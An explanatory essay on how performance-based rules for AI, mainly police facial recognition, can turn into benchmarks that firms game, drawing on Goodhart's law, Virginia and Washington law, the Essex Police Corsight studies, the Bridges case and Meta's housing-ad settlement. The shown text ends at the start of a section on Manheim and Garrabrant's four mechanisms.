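# How AI regulation can become a benchmark that firms try to beat

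## Limits, standards and benchmarks

Regulators often define a harm as a number on a test, such as an error rate that is too high or a difference between groups that is too wide. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.050* (2020), a section of state law on face recognition (software that identifies people by comparing images of their faces), is an example. A company that supplies this software to a public agency must let outsiders test whether it works less well for some groups than others, such as groups defined by race, gender or age. If the tests show a material and unfair difference, the company has ninety days to develop and implement a plan to reduce it. The section does not address whether the agency should use face recognition at all, although another section of *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition* (2020) restricts its use for surveillance.

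A supplier can comply by making the software work equally well for everyone, or by finding a way to raise only the test result. Either way, it can cite the pass in reply to people who objected to the product for some other reason. A rule written to restrain a product may then become a contest, and winning it may help sell the product. This concern applies much more to some kinds of rule than to others, so they need to be considered separately.

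### Four kinds of rule

A prohibition forbids a product or use no matter how well the product performs. If the law bans smoking in restaurants, a restaurant with excellent ventilation must still comply.

A design standard prescribes the means a firm must use. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a requirement to install a hazard warning sign in a certain color scheme. A firm that puts up a more visible sign in other colors still breaks the rule.

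A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a summary of a workshop of US regulators and researchers, gives the example of vegetation beside railroad tracks. A loose standard requires the railroad to keep vegetation from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view. A tight one requires it to keep vegetation at least three feet from the track. The railroad may mow or spray under either standard, but inspectors must use judgment to apply the loose one, whereas they can check the tight one with just a tape measure.

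A duty to manage risk requires a firm to plan. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe rules that require firms to plan for a public goal, with food safety as one of their cases. A food processor under such a rule has to work out where contamination could get in and how to prevent it. The inspector then checks the plan and whether the firm follows it.

Coglianese classifies rules by whether they command means or ends, and by whether they target one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. Prohibitions have no separate category and count as rules about means, because they are commands to avoid an action. A performance standard commands an end but targets one contributor, so leaving part of a problem alone is not a defect if another rule deals with the rest. Most real systems combine different types of rules. The US Federal Railroad Administration, for example,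 sets a performance standard for how well train cars withstand a crash and a design standard for how inspectors examine trains.

US governments have long preferred performance standards. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* recounts that a presidential order of the early 1990s told federal agencies to specify performance objectives wherever feasible, and that President Obama repeated the instruction in 2011. The usual reasons are that firms can look for the cheapest way to reach the result and that the rule does not lock in today's technology. Several people at the 2002 workshop thought performance standards were better than design standards in the vast majority of situations, but acknowledged that hardly anyone had tested this. The main difficulty is measurement. A meter in a smokestack can record emissions continuously, but nuclear meltdowns are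 too rare for anyone to measure a plant's rate of them, so regulators of such disasters have to rely on predictions.

Virginia has tried two of the four kinds of rule on face recognition. In 2021 its legislature barred campus police from buying or deploying the technology unless a statute expressly authorized it. In 2022 it replaced that near-prohibition with a performance standard. The 2022 act expired on July 1, 2026, and the 2021 wording took effect again, according to the Code of Virginia's *§ 23.1-815.1. Facial recognition technology*.

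### Floors, ceilings and benchmarks

A performance standard is often a threshold, as Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues note in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*. The threshold can be a floor, which a product's score must reach, or a ceiling, which it must not exceed.

Virginia's 2022 standard contained both a floor and a ceiling. A system had to find at least 98 percent of true positives, meaning cases in which the person the police are looking for is in the images searched. This floor also set a ceiling of 2 percent on the false negative rate, which is how often a system misses a match that is there. The act set no number for the false positive rate, which is how often a system reports a match that is wrong. It did require "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. That is a ceiling on the performance gap between groups, but it has no figure,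 so it is more like the loose railroad rule than the tight one.

Small differences in wording can change which systems pass. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) summarizes the act as requiring a score of 98 percent across all demographic groups. The code itself required 98 percent on one or more relevant sets of images, plus minimal variation across groups. A system that scored 99 percent for one group and 97 percent for another would fail the rule as summarized but might well meet the code's requirements.

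A benchmark is a fixed test whose scores let people compare and rank products. Virginia used scores from the Face Recognition Vendor Test, a benchmark run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. A floor alone gives a firm at 97 percent a strong reason to gain one more point, but a firm at 99 percent has no reason to improve. A ranking gives both firms a reason to keep improving, because buyers can see who comes first. *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), published by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, says many people consider NIST evaluation essential to getting the highest-quality technology. That is an argument for a ranking, since a floor guarantees only that a product is good enough.

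### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Three often-quoted sentences describe what happens when people use a measure as a target. The first came from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone leans on it to control the economy. In an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the sentence a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation.

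The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from the grade about a particular student.

The psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) discussed how to evaluate government programs in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. Campbell's law, as it is now called, holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the harder people will try to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track. The quotation follows *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which distinguishes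 four mechanisms by which a measure can diverge from a goal.

Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell describe different failures. Suppose a face recognition test has been a fair guide to how systems perform on police photographs, and a state then makes passing it a condition of sale. If Goodhart is right, scores will rise and the link between scores and results in police work will weaken. Strathern's point would be that once every vendor passes, a pass no longer helps a police department choose. Campbell would expect vendors to put pressure on the test and its administrators, and police work itself to shift toward whatever the test measures. Only Campbell predicts that the activity itself gets worse. The failures Goodhart and Strathern describe, a weaker link and a less informative test, can occur without anyone cheating.

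Strathern's wording is the broadest of the three, and taken literally it is false. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections likewise remains a good measure when the target is to eliminate smallpox. On Davies's reading, Goodhart was talking about proxies, numbers that stand in for the state of a complicated system that no one can observe directly, and the lesson is to target the thing one cares about. If wrong matches are the only objection to face recognition, a count of wrong matches in actual use is like the count of smallpox infections, while a laboratory test score is still a proxy for that count.

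Writers on AI policy tend to conflate the three. For instance, *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits Goodhart with observing that people optimize for a metric once they know how others assess them, which is closer to Campbell's idea. Goodhart's later account does move somewhat closer to Campbell's. It adds that authorities who have set a target like to show that they have met it, and may hold back when they notice a regulated firm manipulating the result.

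### The argument in numbered premises

The argument that a rule of this kind can backfire runs as follows.

1. The rule states a harm as a measured gap, either between a product's score and a required score or between the scores of two groups.
2. Firms can close the gap, by improving the product or by improving only its score.
3. Officials, buyers or the public treat the closing of the gap as an answer to the objection to the product.
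4. Part of the objection was never about the gap.

Conclusion: the rule leaves that part of the objection untouched, and it rewards firms for more of what its authors set out to limit.

Goodhart's law is relevant mainly to premise 2, and only for firms that raise their score without improving what it is meant to measure. The rest of the argument could hold even if the measure were flawless and the firm honest.

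The conclusion makes two claims, and a reader could accept one and reject the other. The first is that a rule that measures only the gap does nothing about other objections. The second is that the rule rewards what it was meant to limit. For that to be true, passing must bring the firm a benefit, such as a license, a contract or less public criticism. The rule creates a capability incentive if that benefit gives the firm a reason to make its system more powerful or more widely usable. The second claim also depends on what legislators wanted. If they wanted fewer errors and got them, the rule has not rewarded anything they meant to limit.

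Evidence on premise 1 comes from the text of laws. The Washington State Legislature's *SHB 1654*, a 2019–20 bill that did not become law, fits the premise closely. It restricted government use of face recognition, and one condition for lifting the restrictions was a report by the attorney general that independent tests of the five most common systems showed no statistically significant variation in accuracy between groups. A law that pairs its test with limits on use would count against the premise, and Virginia's 2022 act did this. The Code of Virginia's *§ 52-4.5. Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* listed fourteen permitted purposes for the state police, barred the real-time tracking of identified people in public spaces, and kept matches out of the affidavits that police use to obtain warrants. The premise therefore has to be checked against everything else that governs the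 product, because one section read alone can mislead.

Scores over time show whether firms can close a gap (premise 2). The premise holds for a product if its scores improve, and fails if they stay flat for years or firms leave the market rather than comply. If scores improve, someone has to find out how the firms did it by measuring the product outside the test, on material the firm has not seen or in ordinary use. If those results improve along with the score, the product got better. If only the score improves, the likely explanation is gaming, which means raising a test score by means, lawful or not, that do not reduce the harm the test stands for.

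Premise 3, which concerns what people do with a passing result, is the hardest of the four to document. Published arguments offer some evidence. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, appeared after NIST had reported that the most accurate identification algorithms showed "undetectable" differences between demographic groups. The essay reasonably answers a charge of bias with data about bias, so it would support the premise only if officials or buyers then treated other objections as settled too. A change in the law after a good test result would be stronger evidence, especially if legislators gave the result as their reason. Virginia's move from near-prohibition to a tested standard fits this pattern, but the sequence alone does not show why legislators made the change.

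Virginia's later experience counts somewhat against the idea that passing the test leads police to adopt the technology. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025) describes a survey of local and campus police departments. Of the 154 that gave usable answers, 151 said they had not used face recognition in 2023 or 2024. Their most common reasons were a lack of money, never having considered it, and a lack of staff. They cited negative public perceptions of surveillance less often. Permission therefore did not bring rapid adoption, but the survey reveals little about whether departments thought the test had dealt with the objections, since most seem not to have got as far as considering that question.

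The evidence for or against premise 4 is what objectors said, preferably before the test existed, and what they would accept. An objection is about the gap in performance if the person would drop it once the system stopped making mistakes. But people who do not want the police to be able to identify everyone at a demonstration have more reason to object as the system becomes more accurate. If hearings on a product turned up only complaints about mistakes, the premise would be false for that product, and a well-enforced performance standard might be enough.

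## Harm from errors and harm from use

The fourth premise is that part of the objection was never about the gap. Testing it requires separating error harm, which comes from a system being wrong, from use harm, which comes from someone using the system at all, even when it is right. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the system never makes a mistake and see what harm is left.

Live facial recognition can cause harm both through its errors and through its use. Police cameras film passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, says cameras wrongly identified him and officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. A system that made no errors would have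 spared him this, but it could still keep people away from a demonstration because the police would know who came. Researchers quoted in University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards* warn of this second kind of harm, describing the "incremental and insidious removal" of the conditions that basic freedoms depend on.

As a system becomes more accurate, harm from errors can fall while harm from use rises. Suppose the police put 200 regular protesters on a watchlist and all of them attend a lawful march. A poor system recognizes 100 of them and mistakenly flags 20 bystanders, while a better one recognizes 180 and mistakenly flags two. With the better system, 18 fewer bystanders risk a wrongful stop, but 80 more protesters lose their anonymity.

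A city's ban on the cameras can end the harm from their use but increase the harm from errors. Officers would still have to look for wanted people, but from memory or printed photographs. People make far more mistakes than software at this kind of task, as Policing Insight notes, so wrongful stops could rise.

### The Essex Police studies

Essex Police, which covers a county northeast of London, began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. The software scores how similar two faces are and reports a match when the score exceeds a threshold, which the force set at 55 out of 100. A higher threshold gives fewer false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist.

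Essex Police relied on bias figures from the supplier, Corsight, when it bought its live facial recognition system. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the detective superintendent who authorizes the deployments, repeats Corsight's claim that US government tests found that its gap between groups was among the smallest. But according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, NIST held no information to support the figures that Corsight attributed to it.

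The force then commissioned researchers at the University of Cambridge to test the system. In early 2025 they had 188 people play members of the public and walk past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford during real deployments. The system correctly identified 50.7 percent of the participants on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. According to Jennings, if 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist passed the camera, it would identify ten more of the Black people.

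False alerts were rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* when the study came out in March 2026. Black participants accounted for 23.8 percent of the observations. If false alerts fell on observations at random, four or more out of six would involve Black people only about 3 percent of the time. But six is a very small number, and the researchers called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*.

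The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the same company's software and reached a more favorable result. It used 2022 video of 401 recruits walking through crowds at police deployments in London and Cardiff. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports an identification rate of 89 percent at threshold 55. The rate was highest for Black men, at 94 percent, and lowest for white men, at 86 percent, but the laboratory did not find the differences between groups statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them.

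The recording conditions may explain why one test found 89 percent of people and the other only half. The laboratory filmed on bright, sunny days, used watchlist photographs taken the same day as the video, and had recruits who were told not to look down at their phones. The disagreement about bias is partly about size, since the gap between Black and white participants across both sexes was about 3 points in the laboratory's data and 10 in Cambridge's. It is also partly about what "not significant" means. The laboratory's gap was 3.2 points at both threshold 55 and threshold 40, but the variation by ethnicity was significant only at 40, where results varied less from person to person. The laboratory's test could not distinguish the gap at 55 from chance, but this does not show that the gap was zero.

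Essex Police stopped using the cameras on August 26, 2025, and has given two explanations for the pause. Jennings links it to three false alerts in the preceding nine days, one of them from a tiny, low-quality photograph that the system should have rejected. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, a summary of the testing, says the force paused after receiving the Cambridge results. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

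During the pause, the force raised the minimum image quality and Corsight adjusted the algorithm. A local data ethics committee advised the force not to ignore either study and to ask the two teams together why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The police's chief scientific adviser saw no case for raising the threshold above 55, because the system would then miss more offenders. The force kept it at 55 and resumed using the cameras in April 2026. By the summer it had scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments and made 57 arrests with no false matches, according to company figures in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

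These figures are weak evidence that the update worked. Before the pause, the force had recorded four false alerts in about 2.6 million scans. At that rate, the old software would produce about half a false alert in 353,000 scans, so it might also have produced none. The figures also cannot show whether the gap in correct identifications has closed, because in ordinary use nobody knows which people on the watchlist walked past unrecognized. Essex Police instead cites the supplier's own confirmation that it has reduced the gap. The laboratory tested the software in May 2025, so it probably tested the version before the update.

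### Who loses when a system recognizes one group better

The main finding in Essex was that face recognition worked better on Black faces, the opposite of the bias people usually assume. This makes it harder to say who the bias harms. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified if he or she is Black. The additional matches are correct, so nobody has suffered a mistaken stop. But the police will arrest a larger share of wanted Black people than of wanted white people, and most people would call that unfair even if every arrest is justified.

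The Essex watchlists can also include missing people at risk of harm. For them the disadvantage is reversed, because the system is more likely to overlook a missing white teenager than a missing Black one. Who is worse off therefore depends on what the police do after a match as well as on the size of the gap.

This gap counts as error harm under the test of imagining a perfect system, because a system that missed nobody would have no gap. But the obvious way to close the gap is to recognize more white people. That makes enforcement more equal and white people easier to track, but it doesn't make Black people any harder to track, so a Black resident who objects to the cameras as surveillance gains nothing.

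According to Essex Police, lowering the threshold might also narrow the gap in correct matches, but would produce more false alerts. In the laboratory's test, false alerts mainly affected Black women. With the full watchlist of 180,000 photographs and a threshold of 50, the false alert rate was 2.67 percent for Black women and zero for white women. Lowering the threshold to narrow the gap could therefore increase the disparity in wrongful stops.

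A test of the algorithm also cannot show whether the police put the right people on the watchlist. If officers look disproportionately for Black suspects, a system that is equally accurate for all racial groups will still disproportionately find Black suspects. Essex Police says it does not routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists.

Gender classification software labels a face as male or female without identifying the person. A benchmark such as CelebSET, a set of celebrity photographs, can measure how often the label is wrong, and a wrong label can humiliate someone or lock them out of a service. Critics also object to correct labels, because a shop or an official may have no good reason to sort people by sex, and because a system that labels a transgender person "correctly" by its own definition may expose something that person chose to keep private. People also disagree about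 what counts as correct, since software with only two labels is bound to mislabel people who are neither male nor female. More accurate software reduces the harm from wrong labels, but it also makes it easier to sort people by sex.

### Fewer errors per scan, more scans

Even harm from errors can grow as a system becomes more accurate, if the number of scans rises faster than the false alert rate falls. Suppose a police force scans 1,000,000 faces with a system that gives 1 false alert per 1,000 scans. It gets 1,000 false alerts. If the government then extends scanning to 20,000,000 faces because a better system gives only 1 false alert per 10,000 scans, there will be 2,000 false alerts, twice as many as before, and twenty times as many scans.

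Whether the better system did harm in this example depends on what would have happened without it. If the government would have scanned 20,000,000 faces anyway, the old system would have given 20,000 false alerts, so the improvement prevented 18,000. The improvement is responsible for the additional errors and surveillance only if it caused the expansion.

The rate in the example comes from the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for the police in England and Wales. Its guidance suggests fewer than 1 false alert per 1,000 people in most operations. Actual rates can be far lower. Essex Police had four false alerts before its pause, whereas a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have meant about 2,600. The rate also depends on the length of the watchlist, because every additional photograph is another chance of a false match. The laboratory expects 1 false alert in 57,000 with 1,800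 photographs and 1 in 5,700 with 18,000. If a force buys software with a tenth of the false alert rate but makes its watchlist ten times longer, its overall rate stays the same.

Use of facial recognition is growing in Britain. The Home Office plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50, according to Computer Weekly. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned its first deployment for November 25, in Bath. North Tyneside and Preston councils each operate more than 100 facial recognition cameras, according to Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026).

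More accurate systems could reduce surveillance if they let the police make the same arrests with fewer scans. Essex Police scanned about 21,600 faces per arrest before the pause and about 6,200 after it, according to the company's figures. Better software may have contributed, or the force may have chosen its locations and watchlists differently. A police force could use such a gain to scan fewer people, but an accuracy standard does not require it to.

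### The Bridges case and the argument over error

Aradau and Blanke's *Algorithmic Surveillance and the Political Life of Error* argues that debate over error changes what critics of surveillance can achieve. In their account, nineteenth-century methods of identification, such as fingerprinting, treated error as something to limit. Machine learning developers use it to improve their systems, since each mistake shows where a system needs more data. When critics pointed out that face recognition worked badly on darker-skinned people, companies began collecting more photographs of faces in Africa and Asia. Someone who objects to a system because it makes mistakes may therefore help its makers improve it. The objection also never becomes decisive, because developers can always reduce error a little further.

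The main example is a lawsuit by Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, against South Wales Police. In 2019 the High Court in Cardiff held that the force's use of live facial recognition was lawful and proportionate. The judges accepted that the software could make errors, but treated the officer who checks each match as a safeguard. Their view of that check may be optimistic. Most people are poor at matching unfamiliar faces and think the task is easier than it is, according to written evidence published by UK Parliament.

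Bridges won on appeal in 2020, partly because the force had never tried to establish, directly or through independent testing, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. A police force can fix that by commissioning a test. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software that the South Wales and London forces used, and London's Metropolitan Police said the results gave it the confidence to resume using it, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The laboratory later used nearly the same method to test the Essex force's software, made by Corsight AI, which now advertises the result as proof that its product is equitable.

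This sequence fits Aradau and Blanke's argument, but the case as a whole is less one-sided. The Court of Appeal also held that South Wales Police had left its officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. This objection concerns how the police use the technology, and passing an accuracy test would not resolve it. However, the court rejected Bridges's claim that the interference with his privacy was disproportionate.

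News coverage can narrow the debate in the same way. In 2019, researchers at the University of Essex reviewed the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition trials. One of them, Daragh Murray, stressed that the legal basis was unclear and that the police had made no effective effort to show the trials were necessary. The trade publication *Police Professional* headlined its story "MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases".

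There is good evidence that the fourth premise is true of live facial recognition. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, told Parliament in 2019 that the technology would remain "too great a risk to civil liberties" even if it became more accurate for everyone. That was years before the Essex tests, so the group did not invent the objection after losing the argument about bias. It made the same two-part objection in its response to the pause (Big Brother Watch, 2026), arguing that live facial recognition as general surveillance has no place in a democracy, and that if the police use it anyway, they should at least avoid racial discrimination, which is the only part a test can address.

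Essex Police calls false identification "the central national concern" about the technology and says the studies do not support that concern. Yet its own equality assessment summarizes a survey by University of Essex criminologists that found privacy was the main barrier to public support. The researchers gathered only 115 responses from the public, all around deployments, so the survey does not measure national opinion, but it does show that some people outside campaign groups share the objection. Campaign groups also continued to object despite the good test results. In August 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and seven other groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its plans (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*).

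### Why fewer errors are still a gain

Harm from errors still matters. Wilding and Booth describe a man whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after software that searches stored photographs confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. A wrongful arrest is a grave harm to a particular person, who can complain, sue and show what happened. Officials can count such cases and check whether the number falls. The chilling effect of cameras on political life is much harder to measure, and people disagree about whether it is a harm at all when the police are looking for rapists and missing children. A rule that prevents wrongful arrests does some good even if every other objection stands.

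Evidence of error has also had more practical effect than objections to surveillance. Campaigners had opposed live facial recognition in principle for years without stopping it in Essex. The police force there switched its cameras off for about seven months when it had to deal with false alerts and a study of bias. Critics who refused to discuss error, for fear of helping to improve the system, would have given up their most effective argument.

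The reply is right about error harm but does not refute the fourth premise. A person can welcome fewer wrongful arrests and still oppose the cameras. The conflict arises when someone offers the lower error rate as a reason to put up more of them. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, has said that when she was in charge of justice, her ultimate vision for that part of the system was that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times." Recognizing everyone equally well does not answer an objection to that kind of surveillance.

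### Which AI harms are error harms

The same test of imagining a system that never makes a mistake can sort other AI harms. The table lists them in order, from those that better performance would remove to those it would make worse.

| Harm | What is left if the system makes no mistakes | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic system misses a tumor | Nothing | Error harm |
| Police arrest the wrong person after a false match | Nothing | Error harm |
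| A hiring tool wrongly rejects qualified applicants from one group | Disputes over what counts as qualified | Mostly error harm |
| Cameras find wanted people from one group more often | The choice of whom to put on the watchlist, and the scanning of everyone else | Mixed |
| Software labels people male or female | Sorting people who did not agree to it | Mixed, and largely use harm for its critics |
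| Police identify everyone at a demonstration | All of it, and it grows with accuracy | Use harm |
| A chatbot gives someone working instructions for a weapon | All of it, and it grows with accuracy | Use harm |

A performance standard suits the harms in the first two rows well. For the last two, a higher score on the task is itself the danger. In the middle rows, what counts as an error depends on who decides which answers are correct. If a hiring tool learns to predict which applicants a company's managers would have chosen, and those managers preferred men, the tool can be perfectly accurate by the company's measure and still reject qualified women, who would consider every one of those rejections an error.

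## How a measured gap can be closed

The second premise is that firms can close a measured gap, either by improving the product or by improving only its score. When the gap is between groups of people, a firm has five main options, which differ in whom they help and in whether they make the system more capable. A system becomes more capable when it makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of another.

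| What the firm does | Effect on the worst-served group | Does the system become more capable? |
|---|---|---|
| Improves results for the worst-served group | Fewer errors | Yes |
| Worsens results for the best-served group | None | No, less capable |
| Moves the match threshold | Fewer errors of one kind, more of the other | No |
| Changes who is in the test | None | No |
| Withdraws the product | No errors, but no benefits either | No |

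Of the ways to close a measured gap, only improving results for the worst-served group makes the system more capable and gives that group a better product. A regulator who closes off the easier routes therefore pushes firms toward more capable systems. That is a success if the harm comes from the system's errors, but if the harm comes from its use, stricter enforcement strengthens the incentive to make the system more capable.

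### Five ways to close a gap

False positive rates differ between groups even on good photographs. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) attributes this to developers not training their algorithms on diverse enough faces or to equalize the rates. A developer who collects more photographs of the group that the system confuses most will usually get a better system. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that when NIST tested algorithms that search a database of faces in 2019, the most equitable also ranked among the most accurate. This correlation may exist only because skilled developers tend to build systems that are both accurate and equitable.

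Worsening results for the best-served group is called leveling down. Suppose a screening program finds 90 percent of tumors in one group and 80 percent in another. If it starts ignoring some warning signs in the first group, its rate there can fall to 80 percent, which closes the gap without helping anyone in the second group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness methods do something like this because they measure only the difference between groups. The paper objects to losses that do nothing to help the disadvantaged group. This objection is most convincing in fields such as medicine, where accuracy benefits the person the system assesses. It is less convincing for face recognition, because people who object to being tracked may prefer less accurate cameras.

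Closing a measured gap can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) trained models on US census survey data to predict outcomes such as income and employment, then applied a method that sets a separate cutoff for each group to equalize error rates. Overall accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points, as did accuracy for the worst-served subgroup. In only 1.7 percent of the cases where the method narrowed a gap did accuracy stay within one percentage point of its original level. A rule that also limited the loss of overall accuracy would have blocked nearly all the other cases.

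Moving the match threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. A face recognition system normally applies the same threshold to everyone because, as NIST explains, it cannot adjust itself to the person in the photograph. Suppose it wrongly matches 2 in 100,000 people in one group and 8 in 100,000 in another, and a stricter threshold halves both rates. The difference falls from 6 to 3, but the higher rate is still four times the lower one. The firm would make progress under a rule that limits the difference but not under one that limits the ratio. The stricter threshold does benefit people by reducing wrong matches, and NIST recommends setting the threshold to suit the group with the highest false positive rate. But the software is no better at telling faces apart, and it now misses more of the people it should find. Essex Police faced this trade-off when it kept its threshold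 at 55.

A firm can also narrow the gap by changing who is in the test. NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, searched by an algorithm that falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. A woman who is not in the database has roughly a 20 percent chance of a false match, because the system compares her with 20,000 other women. A man's chance is 0.8 percent. If the tester cuts the number of women to 800, a woman's chance also falls to 0.8 percent and the gap disappears, although the algorithm is the same. This improves the test score but doesn't protect women from false matches unless the deployed database is cut too.

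Withdrawing the product leaves no gap to measure. It is the only one of the five options that ends use harm, but it also ends the benefits, such as finding missing teenagers. A firm might instead stop serving only the group for which its product works worst. The gap would then disappear from the figures, but that group would get no benefit from the product.

### Meta's housing advertisements

A settlement about online advertising shows how easily a rule can leave several of these routes open. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice over who sees housing ads. Meta agreed to reduce the difference, by gender and estimated race, between the audience eligible to see each ad and the audience that sees it. The settlement calls this difference "variance". If the eligible audience is half men and half women but 60 percent of an ad's showings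 go to women, the variance is 10 percent. Among ads shown at least 1,000 times, Meta had to keep the variance below 10 percent for gender in 91.7 percent of cases and for race in 81 percent.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways Meta can meet these targets without giving more people access to housing ads. If an ad has 60,000 showings to women and 40,000 to men, Meta can cut the women's showings to 40,000, which reduces the variance to zero without reaching any more men. It can also show the ad again to men who have already seen it, since the settlement counts showings rather than people. Finally, it can concentrate on small advertisers, because an ad with few showings counts as much toward the target as one with a million.

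The researchers then ran pairs of identical real ads, one with Meta's correction and one without. The correction reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw an ad for the same budget. The extra cost was avoidable, because when the researchers split an ad's budget themselves, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The settlement gave Meta little reason to look for such a method, since its targets don't cover reach or cost.

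Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace limits on gaps with floors, meaning a minimum level of performance for every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping the equality requirement but adding a baseline for each group, based on what the group would get without a fairness rule. Either approach restricts leveling down. But floors have their own weakness when a firm can run more than one system.

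### A better ratio with no one better off

With more than two groups, a regulator needs a single number to summarize the gap. Since 2024, ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard for biometric testing, has required one such measure, the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product. A result of 1 means every group has the same error rate.

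Suppose a system's false match rates for four groups are 1, 1, 1 and 8 per 100,000. The fourth root of their product is about 1.68, and the highest rate divided by that is 4.76. If the developer makes the system worse for the three better-served groups, so that the rates are 4, 4, 4 and 8, the fourth root rises to about 4.76 and the ratio drops to 1.68. The score has improved greatly, but the worst-served group still has 8 false matches per 100,000, and the other three groups have four times as many as before.

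A simpler measure, the difference between the highest and lowest rates, would not help because it also falls, from 7 to 4. Any measure based only on the gap between rates has this weakness. Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, give the extreme case of a system that declares every pair of faces a match. Its false match rate is 100 percent for every group, so it is perfectly fair by such a measure but useless. They recommend comparing fairness and accuracy together and discarding any algorithm that another one beats on both. When they did this with 127 algorithms that NIST had tested, only nine were left.

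The ratio can also penalize a good system. If one group has no errors, the geometric mean is zero and the ratio is undefined. If one group's error rate is close to zero and another's is merely low, the system can look worse than one that is less accurate for both groups. NIST discussed this problem in a 2022 draft, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. A firm with the more accurate system could improve its score by adding errors.

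Holding the overall error rate constant makes it much harder to gain from leveling down. For the table of false positives on its *FRTE Demographics* page, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 3 per 100,000. If the four groups count equally, the system with rates of 4, 4, 4 and 8 averages 5, so the tester has to raise the system's threshold. If all four rates fall in proportion, they become 2.4, 2.4, 2.4 and 4.8. The ratio is still 1.68, but the worst-served group now has 4.8 false matches per 100,000, compared with 8.7 for the original system adjusted to the same average. At the same overall rate, the lower ratio therefore reflects a real advantage for the worst-served group. The higher threshold also worsens the developer's rate of missed matches, which NIST reports separately.

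This does not remove the problem completely. Rates of 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 8 have the same average as rates of 1, 1, 1 and 8, but the ratio is 5.66 for the first set and 4.76 for the second. A developer could therefore improve the ratio by moving from the first set to the second, which makes two groups worse off and one better off while the worst-served group stays at 8. A regulator who wants to know whether the worst-served group has gained also has to check that group's error rate.

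### How scores and goals come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms that can break the link between a score and the goal it stands for, and only one of them requires a firm to misbehave.

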